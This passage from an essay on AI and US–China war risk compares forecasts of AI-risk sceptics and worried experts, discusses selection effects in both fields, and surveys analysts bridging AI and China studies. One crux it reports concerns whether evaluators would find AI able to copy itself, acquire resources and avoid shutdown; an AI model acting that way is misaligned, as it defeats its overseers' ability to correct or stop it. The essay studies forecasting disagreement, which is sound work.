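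At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, so the gap had narrowed from a factor of 250 to about 170. Many participants said that the arguments were not what had moved them. This makes it hard to blame the tournament's result entirely on poor discussion.

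Participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent body such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Settling the question was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

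Both sides gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so its arrival date did not explain their disagreement. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Accepting Ames's AGI date likewise barely changes Cole's estimate.

For the worried group, one of the strongest cruxes was a declared war between major powers lasting at least a year. Karger's explanation is that such a war would speed up investment in AI and so make AI more dangerous. Most of the argument about AGI concerns how AI could lead to war, but this effect of war on AI gives people who care only about AI a good reason to learn about Taiwan.

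The Institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the study replied that temperament might not be the reason, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to offer a theory. Ames has to offer one too, because the three-step route from AGI to war that Ames describes has no precedent, while Cole can point to a dispute that has nearly led to war before.

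For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their views. If the same is true of war risk, a respected China specialist who became worried about AGI would change the field more than another large rise in AI test scores.

Researchers in other subjects seem to do somewhat better. Of the scholars surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Some had run studies together that showed when each side's idea held. AI-focused analysts and China specialists can't run an experiment on a war over AGI, but they could play the same wargame on mixed teams and write down their estimates before and after.

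### Choosing a field because of its dangers

Specialists might worry more because of what they learn, or they might choose their field because they were already worried. Suppose 100 of 1,000 graduates think AI is very dangerous, and 30 of those 100 go to work on AI risk, along with nine of the other 900. About 77% of the people in the field would then think AI is very dangerous, even if working there had changed nobody's mind.

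The studies show some signs of selection. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has treated AI as a major danger for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the 2023 study, the Institute chose people because they disagreed, and it found the worried ones through that movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The worried group's 25% estimate is therefore a poor measure of what AI experts in general believe. The sceptics barely changed their views after 80 hours of work over eight weeks, which suggests that exposure alone doesn't make people worried, although a career in the field involves much longer exposure.

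Selection probably works differently in China studies. Many people take up Chinese because they like the language or want to do business, and have no particular view on war. But those who specialise in the PLA or the Taiwan Strait often do so because they think a conflict is possible, and those who think it unlikely have less reason to stay. To separate these effects, a survey would have to ask people about war risk before they chose a field and again years later.

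### People who work in both fields

A few people and organisations read both literatures. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast founded by Jordan Schneider, translates Chinese writing on AI for American readers. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, reports in English on Chinese AI safety research and policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment traces how China makes its AI rules. His colleague Sam Winter-Levy also reads both literatures, as do Kyle Chan and Ryan Hass at Brookings.

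Brookings and Tsinghua University have also held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. The two governments didn't hold official talks on AI until May 2024. Participants in the unofficial talks have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, a modest but sensible project because each side misreads the other's word for AGI. Such talks can make misunderstandings less likely, but the Chinese participants can't speak for the PLA, and they know their government will hear what they say.

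RAND's AGI initiative has done the most to connect security scholars with AI researchers. Its work includes a chapter by the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe in the volume by Mitre and colleagues. They think traditional arms control would fail for AI because military and civilian systems look alike, so inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. China seems unlikely to join a cartel led by American firms, and a co-author who specialised in China might have pressed that point.

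Few people in the middle publish a number for war, but their written judgements suggest that their estimates would be closer to Cole's than to Ames's. ChinaTalk's writers doubted that Beijing believed it was racing to AGI, and Chan sees little sign of it. Winter-Levy is sceptical that AI will soon make nuclear forces vulnerable, and RAND's Burdette and Demelash think preventive war unlikely. They take AI more seriously than a typical Taiwan specialist does, but their views on how governments would behave are much closer to Cole's. The first worked example represents this combination by giving Cole Ames's AGI date, which raised Cole's total only slightly.

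This is some evidence for Cole's view of governments, because these people know the AI arguments and remain unconvinced. The evidence would be stronger if they had started out undecided, but many trained in political science or Chinese politics before they turned to AI and may have brought their view of governments with them. Brundage, who came to the subject from AI policy, contributed to the same RAND volume and still expects an international crisis by default.
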